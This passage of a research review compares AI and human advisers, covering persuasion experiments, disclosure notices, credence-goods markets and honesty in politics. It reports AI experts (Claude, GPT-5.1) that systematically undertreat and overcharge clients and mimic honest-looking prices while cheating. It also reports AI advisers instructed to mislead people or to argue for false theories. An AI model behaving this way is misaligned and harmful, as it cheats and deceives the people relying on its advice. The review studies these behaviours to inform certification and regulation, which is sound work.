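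The result quantifies displaced harm, the switch from forbidden methods to permitted ones. The adviser moved from false claims to misleading true ones, but it misled people less overall. The study did not test indirect harm, because participants did not know about the instruction and so could not trust the model more because of it. A public certificate would cancel the benefit if it made the truthful model's arguments for false theories about two and a half times as persuasive. For a model that never changed sides, one and a half times would be enough.

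A second conversation could undo the damage. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. A human planner could try to do the same for a saver, but would first have to persuade the saver that the AI had been misleading. That would be harder if the AI were a certified adviser whose individual statements were all true.

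The experiment relied on an instruction to be truthful, which a fund company could delete, rather than a proof of honesty. Its figures estimate what a truth rule might achieve if it worked, but they do not show that anyone could enforce one. GPT-4o is also more than two years old. A newer model may be more reluctant to promote a false theory, but it may also know more true facts that seem to support one, and the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

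### How AI persuaders compare with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human ones in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, had instructions to persuade with information.

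The human debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effect shown in the table is the change in agreement compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI systems' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
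| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their persuasive effect afterwards was 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader did better than the AI average.

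AI also led in the fourth experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems were then 1.5 points ahead. Their lead could matter in a close vote soon after the conversations, or if people talked with the AI repeatedly, but a single conversation is unlikely to settle anyone's opinion for a year.

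These were also paid volunteers talking with strangers by text. A planner who has known a client for ten years and meets the client in person may do much better than a canvasser typing to a stranger.

### Whether a truth rule would remove the lead

The AI systems' lead seems to depend mainly on how much they say. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI system produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to human speed and limited them to human-length messages, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

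Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI systems, which made 12 claims per conversation, while making only about five, judging by the reported increase after coaching. Slowing the AI systems also changed the length and pace of their messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims.

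Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, even though some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. The total number of claims predicted a group's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

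A truth rule would force the AI systems to drop their false claims, and a rough calculation suggests how much persuasiveness they would lose. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, and in the fitted relationship, equal percentage changes in the number of claims have equal effects. The loss would be larger for a less accurate model. In the 2025 experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions. If a model that inaccurate made 37 claims, dropped the false ones and replaced none of them, it would have 23 left and lose about 1.8 points. More than half of the 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters would remain.

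The real loss would probably be smaller, because a model can replace a false claim with a true one almost instantly. Newer models may also make fewer false claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from July 2026 in which the same automated method rated 95.7% of a chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate. The chatbot, which used GPT-5.6-terra, still shifted opinions by 12.6 points. The method is generous, since it counts any claim that scores above 50 out of 100 as accurate, but 70% of the claims scored at least 90. By the same calculation, dropping the inaccurate claims would reduce the shift by about 0.2 points.

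This looks inconsistent with the conspiracy experiments, where an instruction to be truthful removed 60% of the effect. The results probably differ because there are plenty of true arguments for and against most government policies, but far fewer for the claim that the moon landing was faked. The supply of true arguments for Fund A is somewhere in between. An honest adviser could not state a false fee, but it could describe the manager's experience, the companies the fund owns and the fund's three best years, all faster than any planner could reply.

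A limit on length and speed would reduce the lead more reliably than a truth rule, but it would also make the adviser less useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI systems, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A saver who wants to compare forty funds may prefer the quick adviser. Human advisers might instead narrow the gap by sending prepared material or using AI to draft their replies, but the experiment prevented both by disabling copy and paste.

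### Disclosing what the adviser is trying to do

If most of the persuasion comes from accurate claims, a rule can still help the audience by showing whose interests lie behind the selection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with 1,500 British adults, who each talked with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. They assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

- The first group saw no notice. Its support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
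- The second group saw a prominent label stating that the chatbot was an AI system. Its support rose by 13.1 points.
- The third group saw the label, a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the text of those instructions. Its support rose by 6.3 points.

The AI label resembled the notice that the European Union has required under Article 50 of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. The label made no measurable difference, probably because 98% of participants knew they were talking with an AI system even without one.

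Revealing the objective halved the effect. Participants in the third group were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them and argued against it more in their heads. They wrote slightly more messages rather than cutting the conversation short. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, although the chatbot had behaved the same way with everyone.

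A company with a persuasive AI adviser would lose much more from this than it is estimated to lose by dropping false claims. An effect of 6.3 points is below the 6.9 points achieved by professional canvassers and the 8.3 achieved by elite debaters. The comparison is loose, because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. But it suggests that a rule requiring only AI advisers to disclose their objectives could cancel their lead over human advisers. Human persuaders might lose as much under the same rule, but the experiment did not test them.

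The size of the reduction may also be particular to this notice. It revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose, which could make anyone suspicious. An adviser that openly works for a fund company would have no such instruction to reveal, so a notice might reduce its influence less. People may also stop reading the notice once they have seen it many times. Even in the experiment, about a fifth of the third group did not recall it correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice reduced the chatbot's effect by 8.6 points among those who recalled it correctly, compared with about 6.7 for the whole group.

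It is harder to say whether the audience was better off. Participants discounted a chatbot whose claims were almost all accurate. Some may have ignored facts worth knowing, but others may have reasonably allowed for what a one-sided adviser had left out. Opinions on policy have no correct answer to check them against. An experiment with funds could settle this by comparing how much money savers would have ended up with.

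The notice must also be true. A company could show savers a milder set of instructions than the one its adviser follows. A certifier with access to the system could compare the two texts, which is much easier than finding out what a model believes. But the comparison would miss an objective that the company trained into the model but never wrote down.

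## Comparing AI and human experts in markets for advice

A saver has to choose an adviser before that adviser can persuade them of anything, and often can't judge the advice even years later. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) studies credence goods, the economists' term for services where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts them with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, and a saver whose portfolio grew by 5% a year doesn't know whether a cheaper plan would have done better.

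### Three ways to cheat a client

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used a standard model of such a market to compare human experts with AI ones. Four experts compete for four clients. Each client has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The expert finds out at no cost and never makes a mistake. The payoffs are:

- A solved problem is worth 10 to the client. An unsolved one is worth nothing, and the client still has to pay.
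- A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems.
- An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds.
- A client who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

Each expert posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers, before the clients choose. A client who picks an expert must accept whatever treatment follows and pay for it. The expert can then cheat in three ways:

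- Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, as when a planner puts a client with complicated taxes into a standard portfolio.
- Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, such as a managed portfolio for someone who only needed an index fund.
- Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

Undertreatment does the most damage, with a total loss of 6. Solving a big problem creates a gain of 4, the client's benefit of 10 minus the treatment cost of 6, while undertreating it wastes 2. Overtreatment wastes 4, the extra cost of the expensive treatment. Overcharging wastes nothing because it only moves money from the client to the expert.

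If nothing restrains a selfish expert, the most profitable plan is to give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. This solves the problem for half the clients, so a client expects to earn 5 minus the higher price and will enter only if that price is 3 or less. At a price of 3, the client gets 2 and the expert gets 1. The four clients and their experts together earn 12, half of the 24 that honest treatment would produce.

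### Prices that remove the motive to cheat

Suppose clients can see which treatment they received, and the expert must charge the matching price. Economists call this verifiability, although clients can verify only the treatment, not the expert's honesty. Verifiability rules out overcharging, but the expert can still choose the wrong treatment. A selfish expert will choose whichever treatment has the larger mark-up (price minus cost).

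| Prices, cheap / expensive | Mark-ups | What a selfish expert does | Client's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 7 | 2 and 1 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 1 |
| 3 / 8 | 1 and 2 | Always gives the expensive treatment | 2 |
| 3 / 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |

An expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way. Clients who understand this should prefer that expert to any rival with unequal mark-ups, so competition pushes even selfish experts towards honest prices, without anyone having to test their character or certify them. A financial planner who earns $500 whether a client buys Fund A or Fund B sends a simple version of the same signal. A human can do this as easily as an AI company can.

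The signal depends on three conditions. Clients must see which treatment they receive, because otherwise the expert could give the cheap one, charge 7 and earn 5. They must also know what each treatment costs the expert, and savers rarely know what a fund company pays a planner. Finally, an expert with nothing to gain from cheating must choose to be honest.

The third condition often fails with people. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, report that equal mark-ups do not solve the problem in experiments, because sellers differ in how they feel about other people's earnings. In the working-paper version, less than a fourth of the participants behaved as the theory assumes. At the prices of 3 and 7, for example, honest treatment of a small problem leaves the client with a gain of 7 and the expert with a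 gain of 1. An expert who resents the gap can overtreat without earning less, which reduces the client's gain to 3.

### Whom clients approached

Erlei recruited about 300 Americans online to act as experts and 305 to act as clients, all playing for money. Other clients faced AI experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. One version had only the rules of the game. Another also had data from 300 simulated markets in which AI systems played both roles, and a third had 300 observations from the human market.

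When experts faced no restrictions, 66% of clients approached a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% for the three AI versions. Clients had good reason to be wary of the AI experts, which always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. The version with no data charged 5, which left its clients with nothing on average, and the others charged 7, which left theirs with a loss of 2. Among the human experts, only 15% to 20% overcharged, and roughly 30% tried to cheat at least one of four clients.

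Erlei estimates that clients earned between 4.5 and 8.9 less per group of four in the AI markets than in the human one. The experts earned between 1.2 and 6.0 more, even though fewer clients came to them. A company could therefore profit by replacing honest staff with a selfish AI system that the public trusts less.

When clients could see the treatment, the version with human data attracted about as many of them as the human experts did (66% versus 67%). The other two AI versions attracted significantly fewer. The version with human data copied the equal mark-ups that humans tend to use, charging 4 and 8 for a profit of 2 on either treatment. But it gave every client the cheaper treatment, even though the expensive one would have been just as profitable. Its clients got an average of 1, compared with the 4 they would have got from honest treatment at those prices.

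Clients seem to have taken the prices as a promise of honesty, which was reasonable for most people but wrong for this model. Honest pricing is therefore a weaker substitute for a certificate when the adviser is an AI system. A certifier would have to check how the system behaves when it gains nothing by cheating, as well as when cheating is profitable.

A liability rule, which forced experts to solve the client's problem, eliminated the difference in trust between human and AI experts. Between 77% and 78% of clients approached an expert of either kind. Client earnings still differed. The AI version with no data charged 8, and its clients earned 3.3 less per group than clients of human experts. The version with data from simulated markets charged 6, and its clients earned 2.9 more than clients of human experts.

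### Showing clients the AI's objective

The next experiment is the closest to the saver's situation, because clients could see the objectives of AI experts but not the motives of human ones. Human experts could make their own decisions or delegate them to Claude. In one condition, the AI always maximised the expert's earnings. In another, experts who delegated could choose its objective from options that included their own earnings, the joint earnings of expert and client, and fairness between the two.

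A large majority of experts delegated to the AI, and the share rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when they could choose its objective. They most often chose joint earnings or their own earnings, while 20% chose fairness. Erlei then had 610 clients choose between experts. All clients saw the prices and which experts had delegated, but only some saw the AI's objective. The table gives the results for markets where nothing else restrained the experts. The percentages for each type of expert cover only clients who approached an expert.

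| | Experts chose the objective: hidden | Shown | Every AI was selfish: hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who approached any expert | 66% | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Chose an AI maximising joint earnings | 20% | 58% | – | – |
| Chose a selfish AI | 53% | 11% | 80% | 47% |
| Chose a human who had not delegated | – | – | 20% | 53% |
| Average client's earnings | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Average expert's earnings | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

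When experts chose the AI's objective, showing it to clients moved most of the business to AI experts that maximised joint earnings. More clients also entered the market, so the share of all clients served by these AI experts rose from about 13% to about 46%. They charged 4 and 8, while the selfish AI charged 3 and 5, so clients were willing to pay more for an expert with a better objective. Human experts who made their own decisions were no less honest than before, but they had no comparable way to show their motives and lost clients.

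The people who gained were also human experts, who kept the money their AI earned. In a real market, such a rule might therefore shift business from planners who work alone to those who use a certified AI system, and to AI companies.

The same disclosure helped human experts when every AI was selfish. Their share of clients who stayed in the market rose from 20% to 53%, and their share of all clients rose from about 14% to about 30%. With visible treatments or liability, their gains were smaller and could have been due to chance. So who benefits from disclosure depends on what it reveals. If the fund company has told its AI to sell Fund A, many savers would probably go to the planner if they saw that instruction.

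When clients could not see the treatment, experts earned the most, 1.9 on average, if every AI was selfish and clients didn't know it. A company in that position would not volunteer its AI's objective. When clients could see the treatment, experts earned 1.5 if they chose the AI's objective and clients saw it, and no more than 1.0 in any other condition. Companies are therefore more likely to disclose the objective voluntarily where clients can already check part of the service.

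An AI expert with a generous objective may still make dishonest statements. In Erlei's simulations with AI on both sides, an expert told to maximise joint earnings overcharged 92% of the time under liability, because overcharging the client does not change the joint total. An expert told to care about fairness charged the honest price 98% of the time. A regulator that requires companies to disclose their AI's objectives would therefore still need to forbid false bills.

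The main weakness of this evidence is that the experimenter guaranteed the displayed objective. In practice, savers would have to rely on a certifier's imperfect checks, and Erlei warns that without a credible commitment every company would claim to care about its clients. Each market also lasted only one round, so nobody could build or lose a reputation. The experts who chose an objective did not know that clients might see it, and companies that did know would probably choose differently. Because every expert diagnosed perfectly, the results also don't reflect any differences in knowledge between AI and human experts.

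The clients may also have been unusually careful. About 60% of recruits dropped out or failed the comprehension questions, so those who remained probably understood an expert's incentives better than most savers do.

### Newer models and repeat business

A later simulation addresses one of these limits, the single round. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same kind of market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, over 16 rounds, with AI systems as both experts and clients. They compared the results with the human market that Dulleck and colleagues had studied. With no restraints and no way to recognise an expert from earlier rounds, the results were:

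| Experts | Big problems undertreated | Client's earnings per round | Expert's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 99.8% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | 100% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1, joint earnings | 6% | 6.2 | −0.8 |

The newer model cheated as thoroughly as the old one unless its instructions told it to consider the client. Repeating the game did little to stop the cheating, even when clients could recognise experts. An honest model could have refused to cheat without such an instruction, so a certifier should also test a system without giving it an objective. However, the game's instructions called the parties "Player A" and "Player B", and the model might behave differently with a client who describes a real pension.

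The AI experts with generous objectives were honest, but those maximising joint earnings charged too little to cover their costs, which no company could afford for long. The objective shown to clients would have to allow a profit, as it did at the prices of 4 and 8 in the earlier experiment.

The human experts in this comparison were also much less honest than those in Erlei's online experiment. They overcharged 79% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% in Erlei's. The two studies differed in many ways, including how long the game lasted, and neither used professional advisers. Neither is a safe basis for concluding that human advisers are generally more honest than AI ones, or for estimating the difference.

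Although the selfish AI cheated clients, its clients earned twice as much as clients of human experts because competition had pushed its prices down. A rule-maker who looked only at the fraud rate or only at the price would miss this.

The simulation raises a further problem for savers who let an AI system choose an adviser for them. The AI clients paid attention to price levels and ignored mark-ups. In one-round markets with visible treatments, selfish experts charged 5 and 9, which gave them equal mark-ups, and attracted no clients. Experts with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 and attracted every client, although those prices gave them a reason to undertreat. Both groups cheated, so the clients were not wrong to avoid the selfish experts, but they would also have overlooked an honest human expert who used equal mark-ups.

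Many people may be unwilling to rely on AI even when it carries a clear and true label. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants completed three kinds of task, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems, many of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the poor ones but did not make them delegate more often. When the labels revealed everything about quality, participants still gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they could have.

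These labels described quality, and the alternative to AI was the participant's own judgement. If savers treat honesty certificates the same way, certified AI advisers would take clients mainly from uncertified ones, and human planners would lose less business than the quality of the certificate suggests.

### Advisers who are often wrong

Clients in Erlei's markets had to choose an expert from a list of prices. They might respond differently to an expert they could talk to. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions with definite answers, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size.

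In their fourth experiment, 263 American adults answered a set of such questions and then discussed five of them by text with an adviser. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and was told to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. After each conversation, participants could change their answer and then learned which answer was right. In the first four conversations, some advisers were right every time and others half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

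Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The difference already existed in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. The table shows how often the adviser changed the participant's answer in the last conversation.

| Last conversation | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Had been right every time | 90% | 51% |
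| Had been right half the time | 55% | 45% |
| Argued for the true answer | 78% | 65% |
| Argued for the false answer | 63% | 33% |

A good record helped the AI far more than it helped the human advisers, whose 6-point improvement could have been due to chance. The humans may have gained less because they explained correct answers badly. They had no special knowledge of the questions, and even when defending a true answer they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. A professional planner would presumably know the subject better and might benefit more from a good record.

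Human advisers clearly did better when they argued for the true answer. For the AI, this effect was only marginally significant, and the difference between the two effects could have been due to chance. But human advisers did especially badly when they had to argue for a false answer after giving the true one themselves. They succeeded in 26% of those cases, compared with 43% when they argued for a false answer they had chosen at the start.

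A ban on statements an adviser disbelieves would therefore have reduced these people's influence only a little, because they were not good at defending such statements. The AI succeeded with 63% of its false answers, so the same ban would have reduced its influence more. Requiring the AI to be honest gives a human rival some protection, but the rival would still face an AI adviser that succeeded 78% of the time when it told the truth.

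The participants' trust depended heavily on learning who had been right. In another of the experiments, students discussed questions with an AI adviser that had been either right in all four earlier conversations or wrong in all four. It then tried to talk them out of the correct answer they were most sure of. When the students had been told the correct answers along the way, the reliable AI succeeded 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

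Clients in credence-goods markets seldom see an adviser's mistakes, and a certificate might supply some of the information they lack. Jones and colleagues did not test a certificate, so it is unknown whether people would give one as much weight as they give to mistakes they have seen.

Participants also struggled to tell mistakes from deceit. In the first experiment, those whose AI adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations rated accidental error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate misleading (5.9) as about equally likely. The AI had been following instructions to mislead them. A saver who catches an adviser in an error faces the same uncertainty. A test of honesty could reduce that uncertainty even if it didn't prevent errors.

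Participants faced different decisions in the two studies, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Erlei's, where people trusted AI experts less. Erlei's clients had to risk money on an expert with an obvious reason to cheat, before hearing anything from it. Jones and colleagues' participants had no money riding on their answers, and heard fluent arguments from something introduced as "an advisor". Nearly all who talked with the AI recognised it as one, so they were not just mistaking it for a person. An AI adviser may therefore be at a disadvantage when clients decide whom to consult but have an advantage once they start talking, so a certificate would matter more at the first stage.

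### Misconduct among human advisers

Unlike the participants in these experiments, professional advisers can lose their licences and have misconduct recorded publicly. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the records of essentially all financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations. At some of the largest firms, the share exceeded 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

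The 7% figure is a poor estimate of how many advisers are dishonest. It leaves out bad advice that nobody noticed, which may be common with credence goods, and it includes some complaints that firms settled even though the adviser had done nothing wrong. The higher rate of repeat misconduct is more useful because it shows that an adviser's record helps predict their future conduct.

The market only partly uses this information. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 70% of advisers caught were still in the industry a year later. The firms that rehired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many elderly residents and low education levels, which suggests that some firms specialise in clients who don't check for misconduct.

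Any client could have looked up these records for free, yet many advisers kept working after misconduct. This means that a human planner with a clean record gets less credit for it than the evidence justifies. Certificates may be overlooked too, since the savers who most need one may be the least likely to ask for it.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Telling clients about an adviser's motives improved their results in Erlei's experiment, but with human advisers it can make results worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had clients estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each client received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Clients and some advisers earned more when the client's estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

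Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if the client didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 if the client did. Clients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 for clients who didn't know about it, and were less accurate, so the disclosure left them worse off.

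Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers may exaggerate after giving a warning: they expect clients to discount what they say, and they feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned them. The second reason depends on the adviser having a conscience that disclosure can relieve, and an AI system may not have one. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, for example, the chatbot behaved the same way whether or not participants had seen its instructions. The first reason could still apply, because an AI adviser trained on conversations with savers who had seen a notice might learn to exaggerate enough to offset their suspicion.

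Later experiments found the harm less consistent. The title of Ismayilov and Potters's (2013) paper states their result: *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure could improve advice if advisers were able to refuse the conflict of interest, which Cain and colleagues' advisers could not do. Many refused it so that they would have nothing to disclose.

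This difference helps explain why disclosure worked in Erlei's market. Clients there could leave an expert with a bad objective for one with a better objective, whereas clients in the coin experiment had only one adviser, who had a conflict, and had to guess how much to discount the advice. A notice is more likely to help savers if they see it while they can still choose another adviser, and if some advisers are free of the conflict.

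The effect of disclosing a conflict of interest also depends on who discloses it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people could trust an adviser less after learning of a conflict and yet feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell when the information came from an outsider or when people could decide in private. A saver may feel less pressure with an AI adviser, because it has no feelings to hurt. A saver with a human planner would do better to learn about the commission from a regulator before the meeting than from the planner.

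## Finding out whether honesty wins in politics

A saver who picks a dishonest adviser may lose money, but a voter who checks a candidate's honesty will almost never change who governs, because theirs is one vote among thousands or millions. Voters also care about policy and party, and may forgive a lie that helps their side. A certificate of honesty is therefore worth much less in politics than in the market for advice unless enough voters reward honesty. The evidence that they do is weak, and nearly all of it concerns human politicians.

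### Spanish mayors and a coin toss

Most lies go undiscovered, so researchers rarely find out which politicians lie. Janezic and Gallego (2020) got around this by adding a game to a survey of 816 Spanish mayors. The mayors first said how interested they were in a detailed report on the survey's results. At the end, each mayor tossed a coin and would receive the report only if they reported heads. Nobody else saw the coin, so nobody could catch an individual mayor lying, but an honest group would have reported heads about half the time.

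About 68% of the mayors reported heads. If half the mayors actually threw heads, then 18 of every 50 who threw tails, or 36%, misreported. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be between about 30% and 42%. Members of Spain's two major parties lied significantly more than other mayors. Men and women lied equally often.

Mayors who reported heads were also about 8 percentage points more likely to win the next election. That comparison understates the possible advantage of lying, because many of the mayors who reported heads really threw heads. If 36% of mayors would lie whenever they threw tails, they make up 36 of every 68 who reported heads, and the other 32 are honest. An 8-point gap between mayors who reported heads and mayors who reported tails then implies a gap of about 15 points between mayors who would lie and mayors who would not.

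An advantage of that size would matter a great deal, but the 8-point gap has a standard error of 4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 16. The estimate also includes mayors who did not stand again. Among the 627 who did, the gap was 6 points with the same standard error, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Janezic and Gallego reported a link in this smaller group, but only in a statistical model that let the effect of lying vary with how close the previous election had been.

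Other researchers reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and wrote to the journal that the results reflected "an absence of evidence". Janezic and Gallego replied that their critics had found no errors and merely preferred a different kind of statistics. The blog post *Honesty may still pay off in politics #2* argues that this reply misses the point, because a strong result should not depend so much on the choice of method. That criticism seems right, but it shows only that the data cannot settle whether honest mayors do better, worse or equally well.

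Even a firm link between lying and winning would not show why liars won. Voters never heard about the coin, so they could not have rewarded or punished anyone for lying about it. Major parties may have both more liars and better campaign organisations. The prize was a report on the survey, which a hard-working mayor might want more than a lazy one would. Some of the mayors most tempted to lie may therefore have won because they took an interest in their work.

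### When liars win in theory

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Political Campaigns*, Callander and Wilkie (2007) model elections in which candidates can lie about the policies they would carry out, and some are more willing to lie than others. Those more willing to lie have an advantage, but more honest candidates still win a significant fraction of elections. The presence of liars also changes how every candidate campaigns, including those who dislike lying.

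A simpler example shows where the advantage comes from and how a certificate would affect it. Suppose the distance between how a candidate would govern and what the typical voter wants is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Honest candidates state their true distance, while liars state whatever distance wins the most votes. Voters know the share of candidates who are liars, s, but not which ones they are, and they choose the candidate they expect to be closer to them.

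If every liar claimed 0, voters would stop believing that claim, and a liar would do better to claim 0.1. Liars therefore spread their claims across the low numbers until voters find all of those claims equally believable. Voters then expect the same true distance, K, after each of them:

K = √s / (1 + √s)

If 36% of candidates are liars, as the coin toss suggests for the mayors, K is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Voters treat every liar as someone at 0.375, so an honest candidate further away always loses to a liar. An honest candidate who is closer only ties, because voters cannot tell the two apart. If ties are broken at random, the liar wins 81% of contests against honest candidates.

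Liars do best when few other candidates lie, which helps explain why honest politics is hard to maintain. If only 1% of candidates lie, voters believe most claims and a liar beats an honest rival 95% of the time, compared with 76% if 81% lie.

Suppose one honest candidate has a reliable certificate, so voters believe exactly what it claims, and it faces a rival drawn at random from the uncertified candidates.

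| Candidate | Chance of beating a random uncertified rival |
|---|---|
| Liar | 70% |
| Honest, no certificate | 39% |
| Honest, certified | 50% |

The certificate removes the honest candidate's disadvantage but does not give it an advantage on average. Only candidates whose true positions are popular benefit. A candidate whose true position is 0.1 wins 70% of the time without a certificate and every time with one. A candidate at 0.9 wins about 6% of the time either way, because proving that it would govern far from what voters want does not help it.

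Real voters may be more trusting than the ones in this example. Listeners in the disclosure experiments underestimated how much bad news silence concealed, and if voters are similarly slow to suspect false claims, liars would have a larger advantage. The honest candidates in the example also never lie, whereas Callander and Wilkie's more honest candidates may lie when the gain is large enough.

### Promises in laboratory elections

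A campaign promise differs from a claim of fact because the candidate can later make it true. In *Elections and Deceptions*, Corazzini, Kube and colleagues (2014) tested whether promises mean anything when nobody can enforce them. They divided 210 students in Bonn into groups of two candidates and five voters. The winner received a budget of 450 tokens, worth €18, and could share it with the voters or keep it. Before the vote, each candidate promised an amount and could add a short message. The game lasted one round and everyone was anonymous, so a winner who broke a promise faced no punishment.

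On average, the candidates gave about 60% of what they had promised, whereas purely selfish candidates would have promised everything and given nothing. The actual candidates also gave more when a larger share of the voters had supported them, which Corazzini and colleagues attribute to guilt about letting more people down.

Two other versions showed that the promises themselves mattered. When a die roll, not the voters, chose the winner, candidates promised less and gave much less. When voters chose but candidates could not campaign, voters did as badly as they did without an election. Competition pushed candidates to make generous promises, and a dislike of lying made them keep part of them.

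Outside the laboratory, career concerns as well as conscience can affect whether politicians keep their promises. Corazzini and colleagues cite a survey of 18 studies from various countries, in which parties kept 67% of their promises on average. That is more than much of the public believes, though the promises they keep may be the easier ones.

A candidate who keeps every promise can still lose to one who doesn't. Suppose an ordinary candidate promises 300 tokens and delivers 60% of them, or 180, while a fully reliable rival promises and delivers 200. A voter who knows both records should choose the reliable candidate, but one who compares only the promises will choose the ordinary one. In earlier laboratory elections that Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider review, candidates who promised more received more votes. Those candidates also tended to give more, so voting for them was reasonable,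 but voters had no certified candidate to compare them with.

Voters can also learn after an election whether a promise was kept. Lang and Schudy (2020), in *(Dis)honesty and the Value of Transparency for Campaign Promises*, ran repeated elections in which an incumbent faced a new challenger each time. Voters in only some groups could see whether the incumbent had kept the last promise. In those groups, candidates broke fewer promises but made less generous ones, and incumbents won re-election more often. Officials took more of the money for themselves when their record was hidden, although the difference was weak in a version where voters could see some of the circumstances.

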